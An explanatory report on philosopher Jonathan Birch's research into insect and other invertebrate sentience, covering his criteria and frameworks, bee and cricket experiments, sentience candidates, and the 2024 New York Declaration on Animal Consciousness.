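# Jonathan Birch on insect and other invertebrate sentience, and the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness

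## The Foundations of Animal Sentience project and its central ideas

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether insects can suffer, but people already farm, poison and experiment on them, and must decide how to treat them without knowing the answer. Jonathan Birch, a philosopher of biology at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE), studies what would count as evidence of feeling in animals so unlike humans, and what people owe such animals in the meantime. He also led the scientific review that brought octopuses, crabs and lobsters into British law on animal sentience.

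### Sentience, pain and nociception

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Phenomenal consciousness is broader and covers any subjective experience, so an animal could be phenomenally conscious without being sentient. The biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka have speculated that the earliest nerve nets produced a raw feeling without content, rather like static on a television screen. An animal with only this feeling would not be sentient in Birch's sense unless the feeling was pleasant or unpleasant.

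Nociception is the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, and it can occur without felt pain. Someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull their hand away before feeling pain, so the pain cannot have caused the movement. An animal's jerk away from heat therefore shows that it detects the heat and has a reflex, but is poor evidence that it feels pain.

Nobody can observe another creature's feelings directly, so Birch works with markers, which are features of behaviour or anatomy that make sentience more likely without proving it. He compares them to the symptoms of a disease. A marker can be useful even to people who disagree about what consciousness is. Suppose a scientist thinks a theory has a one-in-five chance of being right, and that theory treats a certain kind of learning as good evidence of feeling. She thinks the learning is irrelevant on every other theory. Finding it in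 a crab should still slightly raise her estimate of the chance that the crab is sentient.

### The project and its successor

Birch developed much of this thinking in Foundations of Animal Sentience (ASENT), a project the European Research Council funded with €1.5 million under its Starting Grant scheme for early-career researchers. When LSE announced the grant in 2019, the plan was to identify the basic capacities involved in sentience, describe how sentience varies between species, propose experimental tests with bees as the test case, and work out how sentience bears on welfare and ethical status. Royal Holloway's *Foundations of Animal Sentience* dates the project from January 2020 to December 2024 and lists the university's ecologist Elli Leadbeater as co-investigator. The other main partner was the laboratory of bee researcher Lars Chittka at Queen Mary University of London. LSE's *Foundations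 of Animal Sentience (ASENT)* lists Matilda Gibbons, a Queen Mary doctoral student who tested bumblebees for signs of pain, as a team member.

In the final summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's service for research results, the team claims to have produced a framework of five dimensions of consciousness, a "theory-light" method for contested cases, groundbreaking results on bees, and a precautionary framework for policy. The team itself describes the five-dimension framework as influential and the method as widely adopted. Birch was more guarded about the bee work in an interview for CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*, saying it was "not proof of pain" but did challenge old assumptions about insects.

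The Jeremy Coller Centre for Animal Sentience, also at LSE, is ASENT's successor, and Birch is its first director. Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Lead New Animal Sentience Center* (2025) reported a £4 million donation from the Jeremy Coller Foundation. The centre opened on 30 September 2025, according to LSE's *Animal Sentience*. Its invertebrate work builds on ASENT and Birch's book, and currently consists mainly of preparing an academic book on invertebrate sentience, according to LSE's *Invertebrate Sentience*.

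### Five dimensions of consciousness

In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) argue that it makes little sense to ask whether one animal is more conscious than another, because any single scale would leave out important ways in which experience can differ. They propose five dimensions instead.

Perceptual richness is the amount of detail in what an animal consciously perceives. Each sense has its own degree of richness. Elephants, for example, probably have richer experiences of smell than humans do, but poorer ones of sight. Evaluative richness concerns feelings of good and bad. An animal with high evaluative richness would weigh many things at once in judging its situation and would respond to small changes in any of them. One way to study this is to give animals trade-offs. Rats that had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugar solution put up with more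 cold when the solution was sweeter, which suggests they weigh cold and sweetness in a common currency.

Unity is the integration of experience at a single time, so that everything an animal experiences belongs to one point of view. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the human brain. Nearly all pigeons fail to transfer what they learn through the upper and sideways parts of one eye's visual field to the other eye, so it is at least an open question whether a bird has one perspective or two. Temporality is the integration of experience across time, from the sense that one moment flows into the next to recalling past episodes and imagining future ones. The last dimension, selfhood, is awareness of oneself as distinct from the world. Its simplest form only requires an animal to distinguish events in its own body from events outside. Recognising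 a mark on its own body in a mirror probably takes more, and knowing itself as the subject of a stream of experiences takes more still.

Each species then gets a profile instead of a rank. Birch and colleagues drew conjectural profiles for elephants, the crow family and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), and did not have numerical measures for all five dimensions. The framework describes how consciousness varies among animals that have it, whereas the dispute about insects is whether they are conscious at all.

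### The theory-light strategy

Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, asks how anyone could settle that dispute, and begins with two methods that he thinks fail.

One approach to studying animal consciousness is to complete a theory of human consciousness and then apply it to other animals. For example, according to the global workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, including memory, planning and speech. The theory has solid experimental support because researchers can ask people what they saw. But no other animal has the full human network, and the theory doesn't specify how much of it an animal could lack and still have conscious experience. A less demanding theory covers more animals but has weaker evidence. The neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that the midbrain is enough for consciousness, relying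 heavily on the behaviour of children born with severe damage to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. But those children cannot report what they experience, and they have varying amounts of cortex left. Birch calls this problem the dilemma of demandingness. Only humans meet the conditions that researchers can best support, and the easier a condition is for other animals to meet, the weaker the evidence for it.

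The opposite method is to do without a theory. The philosopher Michael Tye proposed that if pain causes a behaviour in humans, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have some reason to think the cause is different. Birch objects that applying this exception requires a theory after all. A rat's spinal cord can learn to avoid a noxious stimulus after experimenters have disconnected it from the brain. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons, can also learn to avoid one. Birch does not rule out that these systems feel something, but he thinks it credulous to infer it from the learning alone. To block the inference, we need a view about what a nervous system must have in order to feel, and the evidence for such a theory is no better than before.

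Birch takes a middle course that relies on one modest claim, the facilitation hypothesis. The hypothesis is that perceiving a stimulus consciously makes a cluster of cognitive abilities easier to use than perceiving it unconsciously does. Researchers identify these abilities in humans, who can report what they perceived, and then look for the same cluster in another species.

His best-supported candidate is trace conditioning, learning to connect two stimuli separated by a gap in time. Robert Clark and Larry Squire played people a tone and, one second later, blew a puff of air at the eye. Only people who noticed how the tone and the puff were related learned to blink at the right moment. Another candidate is rapid reversal learning. In an experiment by Eoin Travers, Chris Frith and Nicholas Shea, arrowheads on a screen predicted where a target would appear, until the experimenters reversed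 the rule. People who consciously saw the arrowheads adapted within a hundred trials. People did not adapt when a second image followed so quickly that it kept them from being aware of the arrowheads. Birch also suggests learning that crosses the senses, such as linking a smell with a sight, though the human evidence for this conflicts. One group reported that people could link sounds and images they had perceived unconsciously, but Birch doubts that all the subjects were unaware of the sounds.

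Finding these abilities in bees would not be enough to show that they are conscious, since a critic could say that bees manage them without experience. The next step is to try to disable the abilities by masking a stimulus. If this removed the whole cluster in bees and left simpler learning intact, as the hypothesis predicts for humans, consciousness would be a good explanation of the pattern. Researchers can't ask a bee whether the mask worked, but this result would suggest that it had, because a mask that hid nothing would be unlikely to disable just those abilities.

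This asks a lot of experimenters. In 2020 Birch knew of no masking results of this kind for bees, and he did not side with either the scientists who think insects are conscious or those who think they are not. Even a complete set of results would not persuade a critic who denies that cognition can ever be evidence of consciousness, though Birch replies that such a critic is also objecting to consciousness research on humans.

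### Eight criteria for a government

The British government needed an answer sooner. While it was drafting a law on animal sentience, its environment department, Defra, commissioned Birch and four colleagues to assess two groups of invertebrates: the cephalopod molluscs, which include octopuses, squid and cuttlefish, and the decapod crustaceans, which include crabs, lobsters and shrimps. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, judged more than 300 studies against eight criteria, all to do with pain:

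1. The animal has nociceptors, the receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Drugs such as painkillers, or the animal's own neurotransmitters, alter its response to harm in the way one would expect if they were changing how much it hurts.
5. It makes motivational trade-offs, weighing a harm against a reward.
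6. It protects itself flexibly, for instance by tending or guarding the injured spot.
7. It learns to associate harm with neutral cues, or learns new ways of avoiding harm.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller, for instance by coming to prefer the place where it can get one.

The team adapted the list from one that a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics had published in 1991. The older list counted any protective response that resembled the human one, so a reflex could qualify. *Sentience in decapod crustaceans* (Crump, Browning and colleagues, 2022) presented the revised framework in a journal, and thirty commentaries followed. The team then tightened criterion 7 to exclude the simplest classical conditioning, which can also occur in a spinal cord disconnected from the brain.

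The reviewers rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. High or very high confidence on at least seven criteria counted as "very strong" evidence of sentience, five or six as "strong" evidence, and three or four as "substantial" evidence. The reviewers had high or very high confidence that octopuses met seven criteria and that true crabs met five. On 19 November 2021 the government extended its bill to all cephalopods and decapods, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported. The resulting Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 requires ministers to consider these animals' welfare when they make policy.

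The count is a rough measure. It gives every criterion the same weight, although the psychologist Nicola Clayton, in a foreword to the review, found evidence that an animal values painkillers convincing on its own and thought some associative learning possible without sentience. She also wondered whether criteria 4 and 8, which both involve painkillers, tend to be met together, so that an animal might score twice for much the same thing. A low score can simply mean that few people have looked for evidence. Birch and colleagues were never confident that any group failed a criterion, and they withheld high ratings because they lacked positive evidence.

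### Sentience candidates and investigation priorities

In 2020 Birch saw no reason to think the dispute over bees couldn't be resolved. By 2024 he expected reasonable disagreement about such cases to last indefinitely, and he wanted categories that policymakers could apply despite it.

Birch calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence about it meets two conditions. The evidence must imply "a realistic possibility of sentience" that it would be "irresponsible to ignore" in decisions affecting the animal. It must also be "rich enough" for people to identify what might harm the animal's welfare and to devise and assess precautions.

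A realistic possibility of sentience need not be likely, but it does need positive evidence. If being unable to rule sentience out were enough, everything would qualify. Birch takes seriously a range of theories with some evidence behind them, from views on which only primates have the brain mechanisms for sentience to views on which any structure that performs the relevant functions of the vertebrate midbrain could be enough. For practical purposes, he sets aside the idea that a spinal cord could feel on its own. He acknowledges that it is partly a value judgement whether ignoring a possibility would be irresponsible. Two people could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about whether an animal is a sentience candidate.

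The condition about precautions is meant to ensure that policymakers have evidence they can use, as they do for crabs and lobsters. For instance, there is evidence that electrical stunning reduces the nervous system's response to boiling water but does not eliminate it, which is enough to begin comparing methods of slaughter.

An investigation priority is an animal that is not yet a sentience candidate but could plausibly become one with more research. Human activity must also affect it "in ways that may call for precautions" if it became a candidate. The first condition excludes animals already clearly shown to have nothing like the relevant brain structures, since research on them would be wasted. The second focuses research on animals for which continued ignorance could do the most damage, such as those farmed in large numbers.

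The whiteleg shrimp, the world's most commercially important farmed shrimp, belongs to a suborder of decapods that scientists have barely studied for sentience. Birch classes the suborder as an investigation priority. The 2022 Act still protects the shrimp, because the government wanted a single cutoff for protection and Birch's team thought that a law dividing the decapods by suborder would confuse people.

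Birch considers it reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk causing a sentience candidate to suffer without asking which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. Investigation priorities first need urgent research. Birch accepts that an animal could be capable of terrible suffering and still not count as a candidate because nobody had studied it, since the alternative is to guess at what might help. He counts adult insects as sentience candidates, and insect larvae, spiders, snails and nematode worms as investigation priorities.

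## Are insects sentience candidates?

Entomologists long tended to think that insects cannot feel pain, largely because of how insects behave when badly hurt. Birch thinks this evidence is weaker than it looks and that newer experiments suggest insects may feel pain.

### Insects that ignore their injuries

In 1927 the entomologist Harold Bastin published photographs of a dragonfly eating its own detached abdomen and of a wasp with no abdomen drinking syrup, which dripped out behind it. In 1984 C. H. Eisemann and colleagues described a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it, and wrote that they knew of no insect that limped on an injured leg. Such reports influenced the British working party that in 1991 singled out cephalopods as the invertebrates likely to be sentient.

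Birch replies that the same entomologists left room for pain. Bastin granted that insects might feel "discomfort" when someone pinches their antennae. V. B. Wigglesworth had observed that a caterpillar shows no lasting agitation after a nip with forceps, but he was sure that insects could feel pain and thought high temperature was the clearest cause. Eisemann and colleagues advised experimenters to inactivate an insect's nervous system before injuring it, in case it could suffer. Birch suggests that clusters of nerve cells in the thorax and abdomen may deal with injuries locally. If so, the brain might play no part in the response to a crushed foot but still produce good and bad feelings about food, danger or heat.

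Insects may also suppress their reactions, as wounded soldiers sometimes do when they go on fighting. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) raise this possibility in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, and *Caterpillars suppress nocifensive behaviours during the quiescent ‘sphinx’ state* (Kondakath, Messinger and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars respond less to harmful stimuli while they hold a curled defensive posture, and they need their brains to enter that state.

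Some insects do limp when injured. Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026), in *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia in the ant*, burned one foot of each of 30 black garden ants. Twenty minutes later, 43% were limping, compared with 3% of ants that they had only anaesthetised and handled. The observers knew which ants had burns, which could have biased their judgements, and a damaged leg could cause a limp without pain. Ants that had lost a foot also became more sensitive to heat. Four days after the injury, they sped up at 36 °C, whereas uninjured ants sped up at 38 °C. Mammals with chronic pain show a similar change.

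### Experiments on bees

Birch gives more weight to evidence that bees trade off harm against reward. In *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022) gave 41 bumblebees a choice of four feeders. Two always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group of bees. Each pair had its own colour. The bees fed with all four feeders at room temperature, and then with the first pair heated to 55 °C.

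When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating one pair cut its share of the bees' visits from about 50% to 30%, so the bees avoided heat. But they avoided it less when the cool feeders held a weaker sugar solution. Landings without feeding also fell from 2.45 in the first bout to 1.09 in the last, which suggests that the bees had learned the colours and were choosing before they could feel the heat or taste the sugar. A simple reflex could not do this, because it requires remembering what each colour means.

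The experiment varied the sugar but used only one level of heat, and its key result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039; the usual threshold is 0.05). Birch notes that he took no part in the experiment, although three of the paper's authors were associated with his project.

Two years later, Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) tested the old claim that insects never tend their wounds. In *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*, they describe an experiment on 82 bees. They touched one antenna with a probe at 65 °C, touched it with an unheated probe, or left both antennae alone. In the first two minutes after a hot touch, bees groomed that antenna for an average of 6.65 seconds and the other for 0.75 seconds. After an unheated touch, the figures were 1.19 and 0.55 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the full 25 minutes of filming,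 however, hot and unheated touches had much the same effect. The difference between them remained statistically significant after correction for testing many periods only in the first two minutes.

A stricter experiment on crickets makes the result more convincing. The University of Sydney's Thomas White, Kate Lynch and colleagues did much the same to 80 house crickets, giving each one all three treatments in random order. People who did not know which treatment a cricket had received then scored the films. Smithsonian magazine's *Can Insects Feel Pain?* reported in 2026 that crickets were more than twice as likely to groom the antenna after a hot touch as after an unheated one.

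Grooming the right spot does not prove that a bee feels pain, since rats can protect themselves flexibly even after surgeons have disconnected the upper part of their brains. Gibbons and colleagues point out that signals from a bee's antenna go straight to its brain, so the grooming cannot be the insect equivalent of a spinal reflex. Other unconscious explanations remain possible.

The main negative result comes from Groening, Venini and Srinivasan (2017), in *In search of evidence for the experience of pain in honeybees*. They ran two experiments with 540 honeybees each. In one, half the bees wore a clip that pinched a hind leg, and in the other, half had lost the end of a middle leg. All the bees could drink sugar solution with or without morphine. If the injuries hurt and morphine relieved the pain, the injured bees should have taken a larger share of their drink from the morphine feeder,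 but injured and uninjured bees both took about 30% from it. Amputees drank more morphine in total, but they also drank more of the plain solution, perhaps because fighting infection takes energy.

Crump and colleagues think we can learn little from this result. Insects lack the opioid receptors that morphine acts on in vertebrates, and because both feeders were present at once, a bee might never have connected the drug's later effects with the feeder it came from. The lack of these receptors isn't decisive, since Groening and colleagues cite an earlier finding that morphine injections make honeybees less likely to sting in response to electric shocks. The objection about timing is stronger, and a fairer test would let bees learn where relief comes from, for example by giving them the drug in one place and plain sugar in another on separate occasions.

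### Scoring bees and other insects

The eight criteria that Birch's team devised for octopuses and crabs give a rough tally of the evidence for bees. The framework gives a single score to all adult Hymenoptera, the order that includes bees, wasps and ants. Before 2024 they met four criteria: nociceptors, brain regions that combine the senses, motivational trade-offs and associative learning. That counts as "substantial" evidence. The antenna experiment added a fifth, flexible self-protection, which raises the order to "strong" evidence.

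Bees have not yet met the criteria for nerve pathways connecting nociceptors to integrative brain regions, responses to drugs, and valuing painkillers. Only the painkiller criterion has a clear negative result. The change of category shows how coarse the tally is, because a few extra seconds of grooming by 30 bumblebees raised the rating of all wasps and ants.

*Can insects feel pain?* (2022), a wider review by Gibbons, Crump, Birch and colleagues, scored six orders of insects on evidence from more than 300 studies.

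| Adult insects | Criteria met in 2022 | Evidence of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 | Strong |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 | Strong |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 | Substantial |
| Butterflies and moths | 3–4 | Substantial |
| Grasshoppers and crickets | 3–4 | Substantial |
| Beetles | Fewer than 3 | Below "substantial" |

The reviewers found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion. Beetles scored low because hardly anyone has studied them for signs of pain, and the other orders had too little research to be scored. Flies and cockroaches scored highest partly because they include species that scientists have studied in laboratories for decades.

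It is also not obvious that meeting five criteria should be enough to justify precautions. In *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues (2025) defend the threshold with a historical comparison. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds. They judge that the research published up to 1969 would have given birds a confident score on only three of the eight criteria, mostly from work on pigeons. They argue that if the decision to protect birds was right, it is hard to object to protecting animals that meet five.

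One objection is that birds were always more likely than insects to be sentient, so they needed less evidence. Fischer and colleagues reply that regarding birds as automata was far more reasonable in 1970 than it is now. But we may approve of the decision partly because we now know much more about birds, so our approval doesn't show that three criteria were enough at the time. The precedent is also narrow, because the Act left out birds on farms and in research, the settings that matter most for insects.

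### Evidence that does not depend on pain

Birch came to think that the eight criteria focus too much on pain. An insect might feel frustration or pleasure without feeling pain as humans do, and it would still be sentient.

Researchers use judgement bias tests to look for something like mood. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes one version in which bumblebees learned that a blue target offered sugar water and a green one did not. The experimenters then showed them turquoise, a colour between the two. Bees that had just received a surprise drop of sugar flew to the turquoise target sooner, as if they were more inclined to expect a reward. In a related experiment, bees that had experienced a simulated predator attack were more wary of ambiguous colours.

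The behavioural biologists Melissa Bateson and Daniel Nettle have called judgement bias a "gold standard" for assessing mood in animals. Elizabeth Paul and colleagues suggest that if even invertebrates such as insects show the bias, it may not reveal conscious feeling in any animal. Chittka and colleagues give a similar warning about learned helplessness, in which an animal stops trying to escape from repeated shocks. This looks like despair, but experimenters have produced it in headless cockroaches. Birch claims only that judgement bias raises the probability of sentience.

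Bees also have working memory. Honeybees in a maze with many arms avoid the arms they have already searched, and they can remember a colour at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze and choose the matching branch. In humans, conscious perception may control what enters working memory, although some experiments suggest that people can retain cues they never consciously saw.

Flies provide the closest match to the human evidence behind Birch's theory-light strategy. In 2022 Dhruv Grover and colleagues demonstrated trace conditioning in fruit flies, which learned to connect a visual cue with an event that followed after a gap. A distraction during the gap disrupted the learning, which suggests that the flies were using attention and working memory. The learning also relied on different neural mechanisms from learning without a gap. But Birch points out that people in the blinking experiments also learn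 to time their response, and that nobody has shown such timing in insects.

In a commentary on Birch's book, the honeybee researchers Macri and Giurfa also name learning across a gap as a possible way to study insect consciousness, along with emotional states and brain layout. They argue that uncertainty about definitions and methods is a reason to design new experiments. *Insect Consciousness* (2021) is more pessimistic, arguing that researchers do not yet know how to think scientifically about consciousness in species so unlike humans.

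### From bees and flies to all adult insects

By 2024 Birch thought the evidence was good enough to make bees and fruit flies sentience candidates. Most insects have never had their memory or learning tested, so he based his argument for other insects on brain anatomy.

Birch starts from Merker's midbrain theory. As he describes it, the midbrain and some neighbouring structures combine information from the senses with signals about the body's own movements and needs. This produces a continuously updated model of the animal moving through its surroundings, in which some things matter more than others. The animal uses the model to decide what to do next. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that the central complex does the same job in insects. Birch explained in 2020 that the midbrain and the central complex both draw on several senses to model the moving animal and send their output to the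 systems that control movement.

The argument for including every adult insect then runs as follows:

1. All fishes are sentience candidates, including sharks, hagfish and lampreys. Scientists have behavioural evidence from only a few species, but the others share the relevant midbrain structures.
2. All adult insects have a central complex, and it has changed little in the course of evolution.
3. The central complex does the same general kind of work as the vertebrate midbrain, and there is a realistic possibility that this kind of work is enough for sentience.
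4. A few insects, mainly bees and fruit flies, also show behavioural markers of sentience.
5. It would therefore be a double standard to include all fishes but only some insects.

The anatomical claim is well supported. Daniel Turner-Evans and Vivek Jayaraman report that the central complex varies in form between species but that the individual neurons supplying it are remarkably alike. This matters because a claim about insects covers about a million known species, and Birch was unwilling to generalise in the same way about decapods, whose brains vary much more. Similar wiring makes it likely, but does not prove, that a tiny parasitic wasp uses its central complex much as a fruit fly does.

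The comparison with the midbrain is more open to dispute. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* (2021) argues that humans need the cortex for subjective experience and that Merker's evidence does not show otherwise. If that is right, and the same holds for other animals, neither a midbrain in fish nor a similar structure in insects is enough for sentience.

Barron and Klein's argument requires accepting both Merker's theory and a further assumption, that sentience depends on the general type of computation a brain performs, however its neurons carry it out. Birch calls this view large-scale computational functionalism. He admits that many people will doubt it, but thinks it is reasonable enough to take seriously when there is a risk of causing suffering.

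This assumption weakens the charge of a double standard. Fishes and mammals inherited their midbrains from a common ancestor, while the insect central complex resembles a midbrain only in function. Someone who thinks the biological details matter could consistently count every fish as a sentience candidate because of its midbrain, count bees and flies because of their behaviour, and leave out the other insects. Birch's argument works best against people who already accept that the type of computation might be enough for sentience.

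Birch also concedes that one could be consistent by recognising fewer sentience candidates. Instead of adding all the insects, one could reclassify sharks, hagfish, lampreys and every insect except bees and fruit flies as investigation priorities. He calls the choice a delicate judgement on which different expert panels could easily disagree. The choice matters a great deal because including adult insects multiplies the number of candidate species by at least twenty. Partly for that reason, Birch wants some provisional protection for investigation priorities too. He classes insect larvae as investigation priorities because their central complex is not fully developed.

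Fischer and colleagues would generalise one trait at a time. No one has scored fleas for nociceptors, but flies are close relatives and the genes involved are ancient and widespread, so fleas probably have them. Other traits evolve and disappear quickly. Within one subfamily of bees, social living evolved three times and disappeared up to twelve times. Most of the evidence about Hymenoptera comes from large social bees and wasps, although most species in the order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. Scoring each trait by its own history could exclude some insects that the present method includes and include others that it misses.

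### Snails, spiders and nematode worms

Birch thinks the evidence for sentience is still insufficient in the animals he calls investigation priorities, such as snails and slugs. These animals can learn. Sea slugs bite more often when experimenters reward biting, and pond snails come up for air less often after being punished for it. But Björn Brembs and colleagues produced the same kind of reward learning in single neurons taken from a sea slug, so Birch does not count it as evidence of sentience. One study reported that pond snails could connect a smell with an event that followed a 15-second rinse, but some of the smell may have lingered. No one has systematically tested whether snails make subtler trade-offs or prefer places where they can get painkillers.

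The case for spiders is better. *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, can look over two walkways from a platform and choose the one that leads to its prey, even when the other is shorter but has a gap too wide to jump. Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson think the spider plans its route by imagining the options. Louise Barrett thinks it may follow simple rules: keep scanning along a line, turn back at any break, and walk in the direction it looked at most. Cross and Jackson reply that these rules don't explain why *Portia* takes the shorter of two unbroken routes.

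A critic could add another rule to account for that, and Birch doubts that behaviour alone can settle the matter. Brain recordings from rats favour the idea that they simulate routes, but there is no comparable evidence for spiders. He would like researchers to give *Portia* the trade-off and memory tests they have used on bees. For now, he thinks the evidence is too limited to base precautions on.

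The nematode worm *C. elegans* is a harder test of Birch's criteria, because Elizabeth Irvine has argued that it already meets many of them. The worm will cross a dry, harmful barrier to reach an attractive smell, but only if it is hungry enough. Birch does not consider this a motivational trade-off like the bee's, because hunger most likely just makes the worm less sensitive to dryness, acting through a single connection to dampen the neuron that detects the threat. The bee's choice depends on remembered colours that stand for heat and sugar it is not yet sensing.

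The criterion already required enough flexibility to suggest that the animal compares options on a common scale, so this is not just a rule invented to exclude worms. The comparison is still slightly unfair to the worm, because scientists have mapped its circuit and can see how simple it is, while much about how bees decide remains unknown. Birch does not rule out sentience in nematodes, and says he would accept them as candidates if they met many of the criteria.

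Birch puts plants in neither category. Supporters of plant sentience often point to the flexible way plants grow, but animal embryos also develop flexibly before they have a nervous system, and biologists don't take that as a sign of feeling. Plants have nothing that resembles a midbrain or a central complex, and no one has obtained results from them comparable to those from the pain experiments on octopuses. Birch says such results would shake his confidence.

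## The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness

In his own work, Birch argues that every adult insect should be treated as a sentience candidate. In 2024 he also helped write the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, a much shorter statement that researchers with different theories of consciousness could all sign.

### Drafting and signatures

Birch organised the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness with Kristin Andrews, a philosopher at York University in Toronto, and Jeff Sebo, who directs a programme on minds, ethics and policy at New York University (NYU). Andrews explains in *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* that the three met with 39 scholars, including neuroscientists, philosophers and researchers on animal cognition, and "hammered out" the text. They chose a declaration over a review article, which reflects only its authors' views, because they wanted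 to show broad agreement on what she calls a "fairly conservative position".

The organisers launched the declaration at an NYU conference on 19 April 2024. NYU's programme had sessions on methods, vertebrates, invertebrates and public policy, with Lars Chittka presenting the evidence on insects. According to The Hill's *It's 'irresponsible' to ignore widespread consciousness across animal world*, a scientist in the audience told Birch he worried that people would think the declaration irresponsibly overstated the evidence. Birch replied that it was "not a work of advocacy" and that it described the science as fairly as the organisers could.

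The 40 initial signatories included six experts on human consciousness, among them Christof Koch, Anil Seth and David Chalmers. Others studied bats, birds, reptiles, fishes, octopuses, cuttlefish, hermit crabs, bees or fruit flies, and a few worked in law and policy. Mandyam Srinivasan, one of the four bee researchers, co-authored the study in which injured honeybees showed no extra preference for morphine.

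The declaration had 290 signatures by July 2024, when Birch (2024) published *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, 480 by November and 536 by January 2025. The latest available count, from late 2025, is 570. The organisers invited anyone with an advanced degree or other relevant expertise to sign. The longer list includes a professor of English, a retired physicist and a school social worker, and at least three people appear on it twice. The first 40 names are therefore better evidence of expert opinion than those added later.

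### The three claims

Andrews, Birch and Sebo (2024), in *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, make three claims:

1. There is "strong scientific support" for attributing conscious experience to birds and to mammals other than humans.
2. There is "at least a realistic possibility" that every vertebrate is conscious, which brings in fishes, amphibians and reptiles. The same is true of many invertebrates, among them cephalopods, decapods and insects.
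3. When there is a realistic possibility that an animal is conscious, it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions affecting the animal. People should consider the risks to its welfare and use the evidence in deciding how to respond.

The first two claims are about evidence and the third is about ethics, so Birch's description of the declaration as a report on the science fits only those two about evidence. The declaration's best-known predecessor, the Cambridge Declaration on Consciousness of 2012, made no such moral claim. It stated that mammals, birds and many other creatures, including octopuses, have brains complex enough to support conscious experience.

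The organisers put no number on "realistic possibility", but they explain in a background document that the chance is high enough to justify more research and serious consideration of the animals' welfare. This makes the third claim easier to accept, but it also makes the second claim partly ethical. Someone who thinks a small chance of insect consciousness deserves no consideration could deny that the possibility is "realistic" without disputing any experiment.

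One way the declaration differs from Birch's own position is that it concerns consciousness of any kind. The organisers' background document uses "phenomenal consciousness" and "sentience" interchangeably, and includes seeing a colour as well as feeling pain. Birch's book distinguishes between the two terms. The distinction matters because if bees consciously saw colours but nothing ever felt good or bad to them, it would be hard to say what risks to their welfare anyone should consider.

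The declaration also covers insects without limiting the claim to adults, whereas Birch classes larvae only as investigation priorities. Birch requires enough evidence to design precautions before he counts an animal as a sentience candidate, and the declaration has no such requirement. An animal could therefore meet the declaration's standard but not his.

The organisers recommend no specific policy and note that the signatories hold a wide range of moral and political views. But they write in the background document that policymakers should take reasonable steps to reduce welfare risks for all vertebrates and many invertebrates. They say possible suffering deserves consideration in decisions such as whether to support octopus farming. Andrews says that the question of insect consciousness deserves research and that people working with insects should take precautions, but she does not claim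 that insects are obviously conscious.

### The evidence in the background document

The three organisers wrote the background document with Toni Sims, a researcher at NYU. They describe ten examples of recent research. In one, octopuses avoided a chamber where they had felt the effects of an acid injection and came to prefer one where they had received a local anaesthetic. In another, cuttlefish remembered whether they had seen or smelled their prey. Stressed crayfish avoided the bright parts of a maze until researchers gave them anti-anxiety drugs. The other examples concern crows, cleaner wrasse, garter snakes, zebrafish, shore crabs, bees and fruit flies.

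None of the ten concerns an amphibian, although the declaration includes amphibians. Evolutionary relationships can fill some of these gaps. At the launch, Anna Wilkinson, who studies animal cognition at the University of Lincoln, argued that if mammals and birds are conscious, either consciousness evolved separately in each group or both inherited it from a common ancestor. If they inherited it, reptiles are probably conscious too. The argument supports consciousness in insects much less strongly, because their last common ancestor with vertebrates lived far earlier.

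The bee example is a 2022 experiment in which bumblebees rolled small wooden balls. They got no reward and were not practising foraging or mating behaviour. They rolled the balls repeatedly, in varying ways, and did it more when relaxed. The researchers concluded that the behaviour met five criteria for play. If so, the experiment is rare evidence about pleasure in insects, since most research has looked for pain.

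The fruit fly example concerns sleep. Researchers induced two kinds of sleep in flies: a quiet kind with much less brain activity, and an active kind in which the brain stays busy while the body is still. Another team found that flies sleep worse when isolated from other flies. These findings are weaker evidence, because an animal might need two kinds of sleep, or sleep badly alone, whether or not it feels anything. The experiment in which bees traded off heat against sugar seems more relevant, but such trade-offs in bees come up only in passing, in the discussion of crabs.

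Birch compares these markers to the symptoms of a disease. How much a behaviour raises the chance of consciousness depends on how often it would occur without consciousness. Suppose someone puts the chance that bees are conscious at 10%. If conscious bees would be twice as likely to play as unconscious ones, seeing bees play should raise that estimate to about 18%. If unconscious bees would play just as often, the estimate should not change. Doctors can check how common a symptom is among people without the disease, but nobody has a group of animals known to be unconscious to compare with bees.

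Andrews, Birch and Sebo set out this "marker method" in *Evaluating animal consciousness* (*Science*, 2025). Researchers choose one dimension of consciousness, such as feeling pain or seeing an object. They identify behaviour and anatomy associated with it in humans, then look for the same features in another species. A shared behaviour can count as evidence if conscious experience is the best explanation for it in humans.

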